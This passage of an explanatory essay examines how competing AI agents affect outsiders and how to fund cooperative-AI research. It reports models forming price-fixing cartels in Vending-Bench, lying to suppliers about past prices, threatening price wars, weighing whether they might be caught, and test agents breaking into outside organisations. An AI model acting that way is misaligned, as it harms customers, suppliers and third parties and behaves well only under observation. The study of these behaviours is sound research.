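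The exclusion is optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points out that other policies may still cover some AI losses. Cyber or property insurance might pay, for example, if a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain. A dispute over a deposit or a broken contract usually causes no injury or property damage, so the cover that these forms remove would not have applied anyway. The exclusions are better evidence that insurers distrust AI risks in general than that they refuse to cover disputes between agents.

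Exclusions may also be a step towards pricing AI risk properly. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News (*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*) that the new forms help insurers define, price and manage the risk. An insurer that has removed AI from its ordinary policies can sell separate cover for it and collect data on claims. Fenwick notes that some insurers already explicitly cover AI, though exclusions are more common. Frequent, small disputes will produce useful data first. The rarest losses will remain hard to price, particularly if many agents run on one model and fail at the same time, because an insurer can't then use premiums from unaffected clients to pay the claims.

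### How share markets dealt with a rare failure

Trading programs caused such a failure on 6 May 2010. American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest. Investigators at the two market regulators pointed to a program that sold futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another.

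A trading firm could have earned little from a program that was less likely to start such a crash, because most of the benefit would have gone to other investors. Regulators and exchanges provided the remedy. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved circuit breakers that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price had moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Market-wide halts already existed, but the fall was too small to trigger them.

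The remedy took only about five weeks, which suggests that rare failures don't always need years of dedicated research. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the crash happened in public, exchanges had records of the trades, and a few institutions could impose the halt on everyone. Records of agents' disputes over deposits are spread across the private logs of many companies, and nobody has the authority to stop all the agents. A large platform could set up something similar for its own users, such as pausing negotiations when an unusual number break down at once.

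### Conflicts between states

Companies can learn from commercial disputes through bills, lost customers and, perhaps in time, insurance prices. Military conflict provides much less of this feedback. A defence ministry buys systems to deter or defeat an enemy, and a system that never backs down will seem successful in every crisis until one ends in war. Ordinary insurance usually excludes war, and the people who would suffer most are not the ones buying the systems.

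Fearon's problem with promises is also harder to solve here, because no court can hold a powerful state to a settlement. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk of war before one state develops AI far more capable than people. That state's rivals could fear that it would later break any agreement, and so prefer to attack while they still can. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the risk depends on how large and how sudden leaders expect the advantage to be.

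The Cooperative AI Foundation gives research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI as an example of work it wants to fund, and mentions the growing use of AI in high-stakes military situations. Such research can also do harm. It could make threats more believable, and Clifton notes that critics blame some Cold War strategy on naive use of formal models. Governments have strong reasons to avoid accidental war and can test a system in simulated crises, but the results depend on what the designers assume about the other side's strength and determination, which its leaders have strong reasons to misrepresent.

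## Third parties: who pays for the interests of people outside the deal

Avoiding a damaging fight is good for both sides, but it can be bad for everyone else. Two shops that avoid a price war both earn more, and their customers pay higher prices.

### A deal that pleases both customers

Suppose the traveller books the $240 room for a loud party. The traveller and the hotel each gain $60 and would happily use their agents again. But fifteen neighbours each lose sleep they value at $10, a total of $150, so the deal causes a net loss of $30. Two agents have a reason to close any deal with a surplus above zero, but the deal is good overall only if that surplus is larger than the harm to everyone else.

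Better agents make this problem worse. If ordinary agents close 60 out of 100 such deals and better ones close 90, the two sides gain an extra $3,600 and the neighbours lose an extra $4,500. Sales figures and user ratings would both improve. Together, the neighbours would pay up to $150 to stop each party, but Coase's solution requires them to join the bargaining, and few people would set up an agent to avoid losing $10.

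When sellers collude, the outsiders are their own customers, and the sellers' extra profit is money those customers lose.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists first found this problem in simple learning programs. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had such programs repeatedly set prices against one another. The programs used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. According to *Institutional AI*, these programs can come to charge above competitive prices without exchanging messages. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many people doubted that firms would ever use them.

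*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which need no extra training to set prices. Two agents, each acting for one firm, set prices in each of 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with the other firm.

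With the settings that Fish and colleagues took from Calvano's experiment, and a cost of $1 a unit, a firm's sales in each round are:

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*₁)</sup> / (*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*₁)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*₂)</sup> + 1)

Here *p*₁ is the firm's own price, *p*₂ is its competitor's, and the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these approximate results:

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit per round |
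|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | $1.47 each | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge what a monopolist owning both would charge | $1.92 each | 36 each | $34 each |
| One firm undercuts the other | $1.66 and $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

A firm that undercuts its competitor earns about $7 more in that round. If the competitor then returns to the competitive price, the firm earns about $11 less in every later round than if it had left its price alone. A single round of punishment therefore makes the cut unprofitable. The two firms don't need an agreement to keep prices high, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

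Fish and colleagues tested two instructions, with 21 runs for each, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level under both. One instruction was to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopolist's, and to profits close to the highest possible. A manager could write either instruction without thinking of collusion.

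Fish and colleagues then examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Concern about price wars probably explains only part of the original result, since the notes rarely mentioned them. Even so, an agent that its developer had trained to avoid damaging conflict might also charge customers more.

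The main experiment used GPT-4, but Fish and colleagues report that the findings hold for GPT-5.2, which came out more than two years later. They also hold when demand varies at random and when the two firms use different pricing programs. Better general ability has not removed the problem, although no new firms entered the simulated market to undercut the others.

Firms already use related tools. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu recently adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms. That may be a sign of weaker competition, but software that estimates demand better would also raise markups.

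Platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, according to research by Affonso (2026) described in *Institutional AI*. The developer of a shopping agent has a commercial reason to correct these biases, because the people who lose money are its own customers. Companies that sell pricing software to shops don't have the same reason to protect shoppers.

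### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Fish and colleagues' agents could not talk to each other, but agents that can talk have made open agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* describes a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location and may email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own final bank balance. The instructions tell the models that profit is the primary goal and that only the balance counts.

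In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel. It persuaded three competitors, running on other models, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The instructions at that time told models to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. Later results varied a great deal from one model to the next:

| Model | Reported | Price-fixing |
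|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June 2026 | Accepted invitations in the competitive game; formed cartels in 4 of 12 other simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | The only model to propose cartels in five competitive games; formed them in 9 of 12 other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | None in the four games they played against one another |

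The difference between 9 and 4 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The models usually showed awareness of what they were doing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 ruling out price-fixing as illegal "even in a simulation" and later suggesting that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent under one agreement and threatened a price war against a seller that had charged less. Opus 4.8 sent this threat to its competitors, whereas Fish and colleagues' agents mentioned price wars only in their private notes.

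A shop owner could give an agent the same goal in a real market. Defenders of these models can say that the game hurt nobody because the customers were simulated, that the models often noticed this, and that an honest person may bluff at poker. But a model that relies on spotting simulations may sometimes mistake a real market for one.

Customers can be protected when sellers break agreements not to compete. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with other sellers, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Members of real cartels can also break their agreements, because courts won't enforce them. A program that automatically carried out any contract would take away that option. The contracts that worked so well in Tewolde and colleagues' games would also work well for cartels unless someone checked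 their purpose.

### Three reasons to refuse a cartel

The vending game helps to distinguish between restraint imposed by markets, by law and by a developer's choices. Markets restrain sellers through customers, who in these games almost always buy the cheapest drink, so a seller that stays out of a cartel can undercut its members. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to join one and finished ahead of Fable 5, though Andon Labs doesn't say how much the refusals contributed to that result. Market restraint disappears if every seller joins, as happened with Opus 4.6.

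Some of Opus 4.8's refusals look more like the effect of law. It skipped one price agreement because it thought the plan was risky and probably against the rules. Before another, it considered whether someone might report it, then decided that the simulation allowed price coordination and went ahead. An agent that reasons like this will behave well only where it expects to be caught if it doesn't.

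Neither explanation fits Claude Opus 5.5 well. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, although its score depended only on money. Anthropic's training is the most likely cause, though the company may also have been responding to earlier bad publicity. Opus 5 had colluded in every game, so the change is good evidence that a developer can teach this kind of restraint quickly. But a later model could lose it again, as Fable 5 did after the improvement in Opus 4.8.

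Refusing to collude does not have to reduce a model's earnings. GPT-6 Sol stayed out of cartels and still earned an average of $10,530 in the competitive games, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The three models played only one another, so none of them was invited to join a cartel, as Fable 5 had invited Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone, but refusing to collude can't explain that difference, because a model running alone has no one to collude with.

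All three also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run it asked for a discount, didn't get it, and told a new supplier that the discounted price was its current one. The new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. The models avoided one well-known offence but did not deal fairly in general.

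### What people approve of and what they would buy

If customers wanted agents that respect outsiders, companies would have a reason to build them. The best-known evidence on this comes from self-driving cars. In six surveys, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked what such a car should do if every option would kill somebody (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2015). Most people approved of a car that minimized deaths, even if that meant sacrificing its own passengers.

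They were much less keen to buy one. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which summarises the surveys, reports that support for minimising deaths also fell when people imagined a colleague or relative in the car. People thought cars should do more to minimise total deaths than they expected real cars to do. Bonnefon and colleagues also found that people disliked the idea of a law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths, and would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law. A rule that made the cars safer for pedestrians could therefore delay a technology that saves lives overall.

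A buyer of an AI agent faces a similar choice, since the agent's restraint benefits strangers and leaves the buyer worse off. But the stakes are usually much lower. People may refuse to risk their child's life for strangers and still accept an agent that holds only one restaurant table at a time. In Anthropic's book exchange, instructing an agent to look after other participants left its owner only slightly worse off. The surveys also asked about imaginary purchases, and people may answer differently when they have to pay.

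People may harm outsiders even when avoiding it would cost little, because delegation can make bad behaviour feel less personal. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. Most people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but most cheated when a machine did the reporting and they only chose how far it should favour profit over accuracy. Similarly, a shop owner who would never phone a competitor to fix prices might tell an agent to maximise profit and not ask how.

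Many buyers of agents are companies, which can be sued and boycotted. A hotel chain has more to lose from a scandal than a traveller does, so large firms may ask for agents that show restraint toward outsiders, even where individuals would not pay for it. But they will mostly ask for restraint that protects them from scandals and lawsuits.

### What developers have already written down

The strongest evidence against the view that outsiders will be neglected is that the largest developers already ask their models to consider them, without waiting for customers to demand it. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, includes "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf" among the standards of a good professional. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.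 Under the constitution, a harm also counts as worse when it affects more people.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its first version, from May 2024, the company's models should consider benefits and harms to "a broad range of stakeholders", including the general public, and comply with the law. These principles cover a cartel arranged by email, but it is much less clear what they require of two pricing agents that only watch each other's prices, since each is doing what its owner asked and may be breaking no law.

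A written rule also has to shape behaviour. Opus 5.5 invented a price history, and earlier Claude models formed cartels. Both are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties. The rules still matter because outsiders can hold a company to them, whereas without them Andon Labs' findings would show only that a model is good at making money.

Some people would go further and give AI systems mild drives to help society, so that they act as good citizens as well as good assistants. A critic asked who is supposed to act on this idea, arguing that if customers don't want these drives, a company that adds them imposes its values on its customers and will lose some to competitors. The critic suggested changing what customers want, passing a law, or taxing AI systems less if they do more for other people. The proposal's defender replied that society has the duty to act, by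 setting a common expectation, and agreed that it could be a mistake for one company to act alone.

They disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that restraint has a cost and that a single developer cannot easily bear it. An agent that refuses to fix prices denies its owner a profit that the law already forbids, so the owner has no reasonable complaint. An agent that turns down a legal deal because it would annoy the neighbours is harder to defend, because the owner never agreed to give up profit for the neighbours' sake and may not know that the agent did so.

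A developer can answer part of this objection by telling customers in advance what its agents won't do. The negotiating norms Anthropic has reportedly considered would work better if customers knew about them beforehand, and so would a limit on restaurant bookings. Customers could still switch to an agent without the limit unless the same limit applied to every developer.

### What the law adds

Competition law already applies the same limit to everyone, but only to certain conduct. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices. If two shop owners had written the emails from the vending game, prosecutors would have an easy case, and a company whose agent wrote them would probably be liable. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'the model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

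Competitors that each use their own agents are a harder case, because they made no agreement. American courts don't generally treat it as illegal for competitors to watch one another's public prices and respond, even if everyone's prices end up high. A regulator could try to control the agents' instructions instead, but both instructions in the experiment looked innocent, so it would have to test what each one does in a market.

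Recent state laws address the related problem of competitors using the same pricing software. In 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with programs that coordinate prices among them. Since January 2026, California has forbidden companies to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure others into following its prices. Shops that give their data to the same pricing company are an obvious target for such laws. It would be harder to bring a case against shops that each simply tell a language model to maximise profit, because somebody would still have to prove an agreement or pressure, even if the shops used the same model.

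Competition law can also discourage openness. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice that companies should not publish information about their pricing algorithms, since regulators might treat it as a signal to competitors. The worry has some basis, because if two sellers' agents could inspect each other's programs, they could check that neither plans to cut its price.

The law of agency, by contrast, requires a human agent, such as an estate agent, to act loyally for the client. An estate agent who accepts $5,000 less because the buyer's family seems nice has broken that duty. But a client cannot authorise fraud, and the agent may be personally liable for harm to others. The law therefore supports honesty towards outsiders but not generosity at the client's expense.

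American law does not treat a computer program as a legal agent, so any duty of loyalty would fall on the company that provides it. Courts have not settled how much loyalty that company owes its customers. If they hold it to the standard of an estate agent, customers could bring claims against a developer that makes its agents considerate of outsiders without telling them. If they require much less, a developer could make its agents considerate of outsiders, but it could also make them favour its advertisers. A law could resolve this by stating which interests of outsiders an agent must respect, so that customers could no longer claim that respecting those interests is disloyal.

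### Harm that people can see

Developers did react strongly when their agents harmed outsiders in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for release for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during its own tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents.

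These pauses delayed the companies while they were competing for customers, so they are evidence that developers will sometimes accept delays to protect outsiders. But the victims were organisations that could identify the attack, prove who was responsible and complain in public. The developers also had their own reason to pause, since an agent that breaks out of a test is a danger to the company running it.

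If pricing agents add 5 cents to each of 200 million purchases, customers lose $10 million in total, but no customer loses enough to complain or even notice. The sellers have no reason to look for a fault, and the developer has no incident to investigate. Andon Labs suspects that ease of detection also affects what some models are willing to do. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it did. The company warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

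Someone has to look for this kind of harm. Fish and colleagues, who are university economists and computer scientists, funded their work partly with public and university grants and also had support from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A competition authority could run similar tests on pricing products before firms adopt them widely. A firm that sells such a product has little reason to run these tests, because higher profits for every seller would worry a regulator but attract the firm's customers.

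## What commercial supply does to the case for funding cooperative AI

A grant to test pricing agents adds the years for which the world has a result it would otherwise lack. That is one year if a company would have published the same test a year later, and every year from then on if nobody else would ever have done the work. Funders therefore have to guess what would have happened without the grant.

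### Counting the years

Suppose a funder compares two projects over the next ten years, and either grant would deliver its result at once. One result is a method for training teams of agents that work for the same company. The other is a public test of whether pricing agents overcharge shoppers.

Companies want the training method, so suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them releases it in year 2 and a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever does. The grant then adds two years in the first case and ten in the second, an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 years. Sellers of pricing agents have little reason to pay for the test, so suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it appears in year 5 and an 80 per cent chance that it never does. The grant then adds an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 years.

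These chances are invented, but their order fits what companies have done so far. A way for strangers' agents to rely on each other's promises probably falls somewhere in between, because payment firms have paid for proof that a customer agreed to a purchase and for little else. A 50 per cent chance in year 4 would give 7 years.

Real grants don't deliver at once. If each project took three years, the grants would add much less:

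| Result | Chance that companies produce it | Years added if the grant delivers at once | Years added if it takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method for teams | 90% in year 2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Promises between strangers' agents | 50% in year 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Test for pricing agents | 20% in year 5 | 9 | 6 |

A slow grant loses most of its value where companies move quickly. The grant for the training method, for example, now helps only in the unlikely case that companies never produce the method.

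The project that adds the most years isn't always the best one to fund. Suppose both grants cost the same and deliver at once, and the training method is worth $40 million a year to the world and the pricing test $10 million. The training grant adds 2.8 years, worth $112 million, and the testing grant adds 9 years, worth $90 million. The training grant adds more value whenever a year of the training method is worth more than about 3.2 times a year of the pricing test.

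Tractability can also reverse the ranking of the two projects. If a year of each result were worth the same, but the training project had an 80 per cent chance of success and the testing project only 20 per cent, the training grant would add 2.24 years on average and the testing grant 1.8. This could easily happen, because the reasons companies leave a problem alone may also make it hard for anyone else to solve. For example, a researcher who wants to test pricing agents under realistic conditions needs sales records that shops keep private.

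Funders rarely know these chances, so they use simpler rules. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation said it was reluctant to fund commercially valuable research because such work can usually attract other money. It admitted that judging what would happen without a grant is often hard.

The rule is a sensible shortcut, but it can rule out good projects, such as a method that would sell for less than it costs to develop but is worth far more to the world. The joint call of 2026 handles such cases better because it asks why businesses would fail to solve the problem.

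### Critch's scores for research areas

In 2020 Critch compared ten areas of AI research in a similar spirit. He scored how much work in each area could help existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Six of the areas bear on agents that deal with one another:

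| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Working out what people want | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents by reward as they interact | 2/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping AI systems from causing unintended harm | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
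| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | Making AI systems' reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch's neglect score mainly reflects how far an area falls short of the attention he thinks it deserves. He gave research on human-robot interaction 4/10 for 2020, although the field was already established, because he would like most AI researchers to move into it. He would have given it 3/10 if he had compared it with the other areas by size alone. The score therefore doesn't measure how many years a grant adds, which depends on what other people would do.

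He expected neglected research areas to gain attention fastest where companies need the results. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer, so he thought preference learning would never lack funding. He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing because agents that learn together give one another useful practice. He thought companies would most likely use it to run fleets of machines that interact at high speed.

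That expected use also explains the low score for helpfulness. Critch feared that such fleets could endanger people. He saw the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate even though they compete. Such work could prevent fights between companies' machines that harm bystanders. But he warned that it could also help machines cooperate or collude in ways that exclude people, who might gradually lose influence.

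### The forecast against 2026

If neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning fell steadily from 4/10 in 2020 to 0/10 in 2030, it would be about 1.6/10 in 2026. Nobody has repeated the scoring, but the evidence on agent teams allows a rough check of that figure.

Critch was right that companies would want many agents to work together, but he seems to have been less right about how they would achieve this. Khatua and colleagues observed that most developers arrange already trained models into teams, so companies have met much of the demand without the kind of training that Critch expected to become popular. But companies keep many of their training methods secret and may be doing more of this training than outsiders know.

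A research area can also attract plenty of work while the part that matters most for safety attracts little. Critch made this point about fairness in machine learning. He scored its neglect at only 3/10 in 2020 but thought hardly anyone in the area was working on society-wide safety. The same could happen to research on interacting agents if companies pay for work on agents that share a goal but not on agents that represent rivals. He doubted the area would become more civic-minded unless researchers changed their thinking. The 2026 joint call is an attempt to change that thinking.

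His forecast therefore looks reasonable for teams of agents working for one principal and too optimistic for interactions between agents with different principals. A score near zero for the whole area in 2030 would be a poor reason to turn down a project on disputes between agents acting for strangers.

### Why group decisions and accountability scored higher

Critch distinguishes consumer demand, such as a customer's wish for a cheaper room, from what he calls governance demand, meaning social and political pressure on companies to produce or avoid effects on society as a whole. A public demand that pricing agents not overcharge everyone is an example of governance demand, and customers cannot express it through individual purchases.

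He thinks research can make such demands easier to enforce. Lawmakers usually hesitate to require something that looks technically impossible. If a reliable test for pricing agents is ten years of research away, companies can argue that a rule against harmful pricing agents would be unreasonable. Once researchers publish a working test, that will be harder to argue. The research can therefore be useful even if no company would buy it.

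Computational social choice covers questions such as how to combine many people's preferences fairly. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia at Harvard $233,264 for work on AI systems that act for a whole group. One of his methods chooses the result that maximises the product of everyone's gains, the rule Cognizant's arbiter uses for a buyer and a seller. Critch expected the area to become more popular as companies came under pressure to make decisions for society. He still forecast a score of 4/10 for 2030, because he thought the subject was far from ready for what AI would require.

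Accountability scored even higher for both helpfulness and neglect, because very little technical work on it existed. Critch compared AI companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need permission to develop synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits. He hoped that researchers who studied how to hold an AI product accountable would start asking how to hold its maker accountable too.

Critch scored accountability above multi-agent reinforcement learning on helpfulness and on neglect at all three dates, so no weighting of those scores would change the order. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored higher only on educational value, at 6/10 against 3/10, because researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. Someone funding a doctoral student might reasonably care about that.

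His reasoning about side effects applies to pricing agents. He expected this area to remain neglected because it is easier to punish harm under the law when one party is responsible than when several cause it together. When two shops' agents raise prices by watching each other, neither shop is clearly to blame.

Interpretability is both commercially attractive and important. Critch scored it 8/10 for helpfulness but expected its neglect score to fall to 2/10, because companies can develop products faster when they understand their own systems. Measured by added years, a grant for interpretability was worth more in 2020 than it will be once companies are paying for the same results.

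These scores depend on what Critch worries about. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he describes externalities from many competing AI systems and their owners as the most likely source of existential risk. A funder who worried more about one powerful system escaping its developer's control, or who mainly wanted to protect shoppers from high prices, would rank the areas differently.

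### What funders are spending

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners offered up to $10 million through their joint call, in grants of up to $300,000 and grants of between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000 each. The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026, but by late October the foundation had not listed any awards among its announcements.

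The foundation's own grants have been smaller. By 2025 they ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. The twelve grants it had listed by December 2024 total roughly $3.1 million, for projects running from 2021 to 2026. For doctoral students, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no tuition or living costs. Because students need other funding to cover those, the fellowship probably adds few new researchers, though it may lead some existing ones to choose this subject.

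A small grant can attract much more work than it pays for. The foundation spent $134,175 on a contest that tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners when their interests partly conflict. The contest drew 672 entries from 117 teams, who competed for prizes of only $10,000.

ARIA, the British research agency that also supports the joint call, has the largest programme. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a budget of nearly £50 million for helping agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another's actions securely. It has three parts:

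- The Arena will be a physical space in Britain where agents run organisations in a small economy, trading and selling real products. ARIA has chosen Andon Labs, which runs the vending machine tests, as one of the builders. The opening has slipped from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the contract to build it is worth up to £10 million.
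- The tooling track pays for software that any developer can use, including tools for negotiation and security.
- The fundamental research track looks for mathematical guarantees about how agents will behave.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered research grants of £100,000 to £3 million. It planned for four to six tooling teams, three research centres and four to twelve other research teams. By early October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed seven tooling projects. One, at the University of Edinburgh, analyses the security of protocols for groups of agents, and another designs such protocols automatically. Only two research teams had started. One is investigating whether AI models can have confidentiality built in, and the other is working on models that provide proofs with their answers.

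Most of this money therefore goes to making agents' dealings secure, which companies also have some reason to pay for. ARIA's tools may still add a lot, because anyone can inspect and reuse them, unlike a security tool that a payment firm keeps to itself. But they do less for shoppers when two secure agents both charge high prices.

ARIA also accepts applications from companies of any size, so it has to judge what each company would have done without public money. Amin and Wichers report in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, an investigation of ARIA as a whole, that some recipients of its funding already had billionaire investors. ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, but that doesn't show whether private investors would have paid for the same work. The investors' wealth doesn't show this either, since they may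 have had no interest in that particular project.

Funders of neighbouring subjects also pay for some relevant work. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the British government's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for research that includes economics and game theory. OpenAI said it contributed partly because outside researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans.

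### Why commercial totals say little

The online sales that Salesforce expected AI tools to influence around Cyber Monday are worth more than 7,000 times the joint call, but that figure is what shoppers spent on their purchases, not what companies spent on agents.

Even a reliable figure for companies' spending on agents would be hard to compare with grants. Suppose companies spend $1 billion in a year: $700 million on computers to run the agents, $250 million on marketing and general improvements, and $50 million on training agents to deal with one another. Of the $50 million, $40 million goes to training them to win larger shares and $10 million to training them to reach agreement more often. A $10 million grant programme for reaching agreement would equal 1 per cent of total spending but would double the spending on that skill. If the grants went to protecting third parties instead, they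 would fund work on which companies spent nothing.

Companies also duplicate one another's work. If ten companies each spend $3 million on solving the same kind of stand-off and keep the solution secret, they spend $30 million for a result that one published project might deliver for $3 million. Some commercial spending also makes the problem worse, because a company that trains its agents to extract other agents' price limits gives other companies a reason to pay for protection.

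Researchers can study negotiating agents cheaply because companies have already paid to develop the underlying models. Commercial spending can therefore make a grant more productive, even as it reduces how many years sooner the grant brings about a result. Total spending figures don't show either effect, so a funder learns more by asking which companies would pay for a particular result, and how soon.

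### Reasons to fund work that companies may do anyway

Early research can influence a standard before the standard becomes hard to replace. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the example of the early internet, whose designers often left security out of its protocols. They argue that the internet remains far less secure as a result.

The calculation of added years assumes that a company's version is as good as the one a grant would have paid for. Suppose instead that companies have a 90 per cent chance of releasing a standard in year 2, but that standard has a weakness that halves its value, and nobody can replace the standard later. A grant that delivers a sound version now then adds two full years plus half the value of the next eight, equivalent to six years. Including the 10 per cent chance that companies never produce a standard, the average gain from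 the grant rises from 2.8 to 6.4 years.

This works only if companies adopt the better version. If they do so one time in four, the grant adds just 1.6 years. Researchers can improve the odds by making the safer option cheap, because designers are more likely to include a safety feature that costs them little, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. The argument is stronger for ways to settle disputes, which have no common standard yet, than for message formats, where A2A already has wide support. A poor first version can also sometimes be fixed later, as happened with A2A's signed cards.

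Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend preparing ideas for times of crisis. After a serious failure, regulators may suddenly need a remedy, and they can act faster if researchers have already tested one. A grant for such research may appear to achieve nothing for years.

Publishing results can also help people who would otherwise go without. Suppose companies will probably release a skill in year 2, as in the training method example, but only 30 per cent of those who could benefit will pay for it. The grant then adds 2.8 years for those who pay and ten years for everyone else, an average of about 7.8 years.

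But a traveller can't use a research paper directly. Someone has to build its findings into an agent and pay for the computing power to run it, and in Anthropic's experiments the strength of the model made the largest difference. Published research therefore helps poorer users most when it provides ready-made protection, such as open software that stops an agent from revealing its price limit.

### Ways a grant can achieve less than it seems

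A grant's value depends on whether its result is good to have, as well as on how many extra years the world has it. Suppose a method for working out the other side's limits produces better deals worth $10 million a year, but causes $12 million a year of harm because negotiations break down and people have to defend themselves against it. The net harm is $2 million a year, so a grant that adds 2.8 years does $5.6 million of harm, and one that adds nine years does $18 million. Grants add more years when research is neglected, so if the research is harmful, neglect is a reason not to fund it.

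Critch saw a similar danger in basic research on how agents make decisions. Advertisers could use a very good understanding of human choices to manipulate public opinion. He didn't think researchers needed to keep their work secret, since fundamental results are hard to communicate even when researchers try to. He recommended applying those results in areas such as fairness and accountability. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that naive attempts to improve safety can backfire, and they propose judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general ability.

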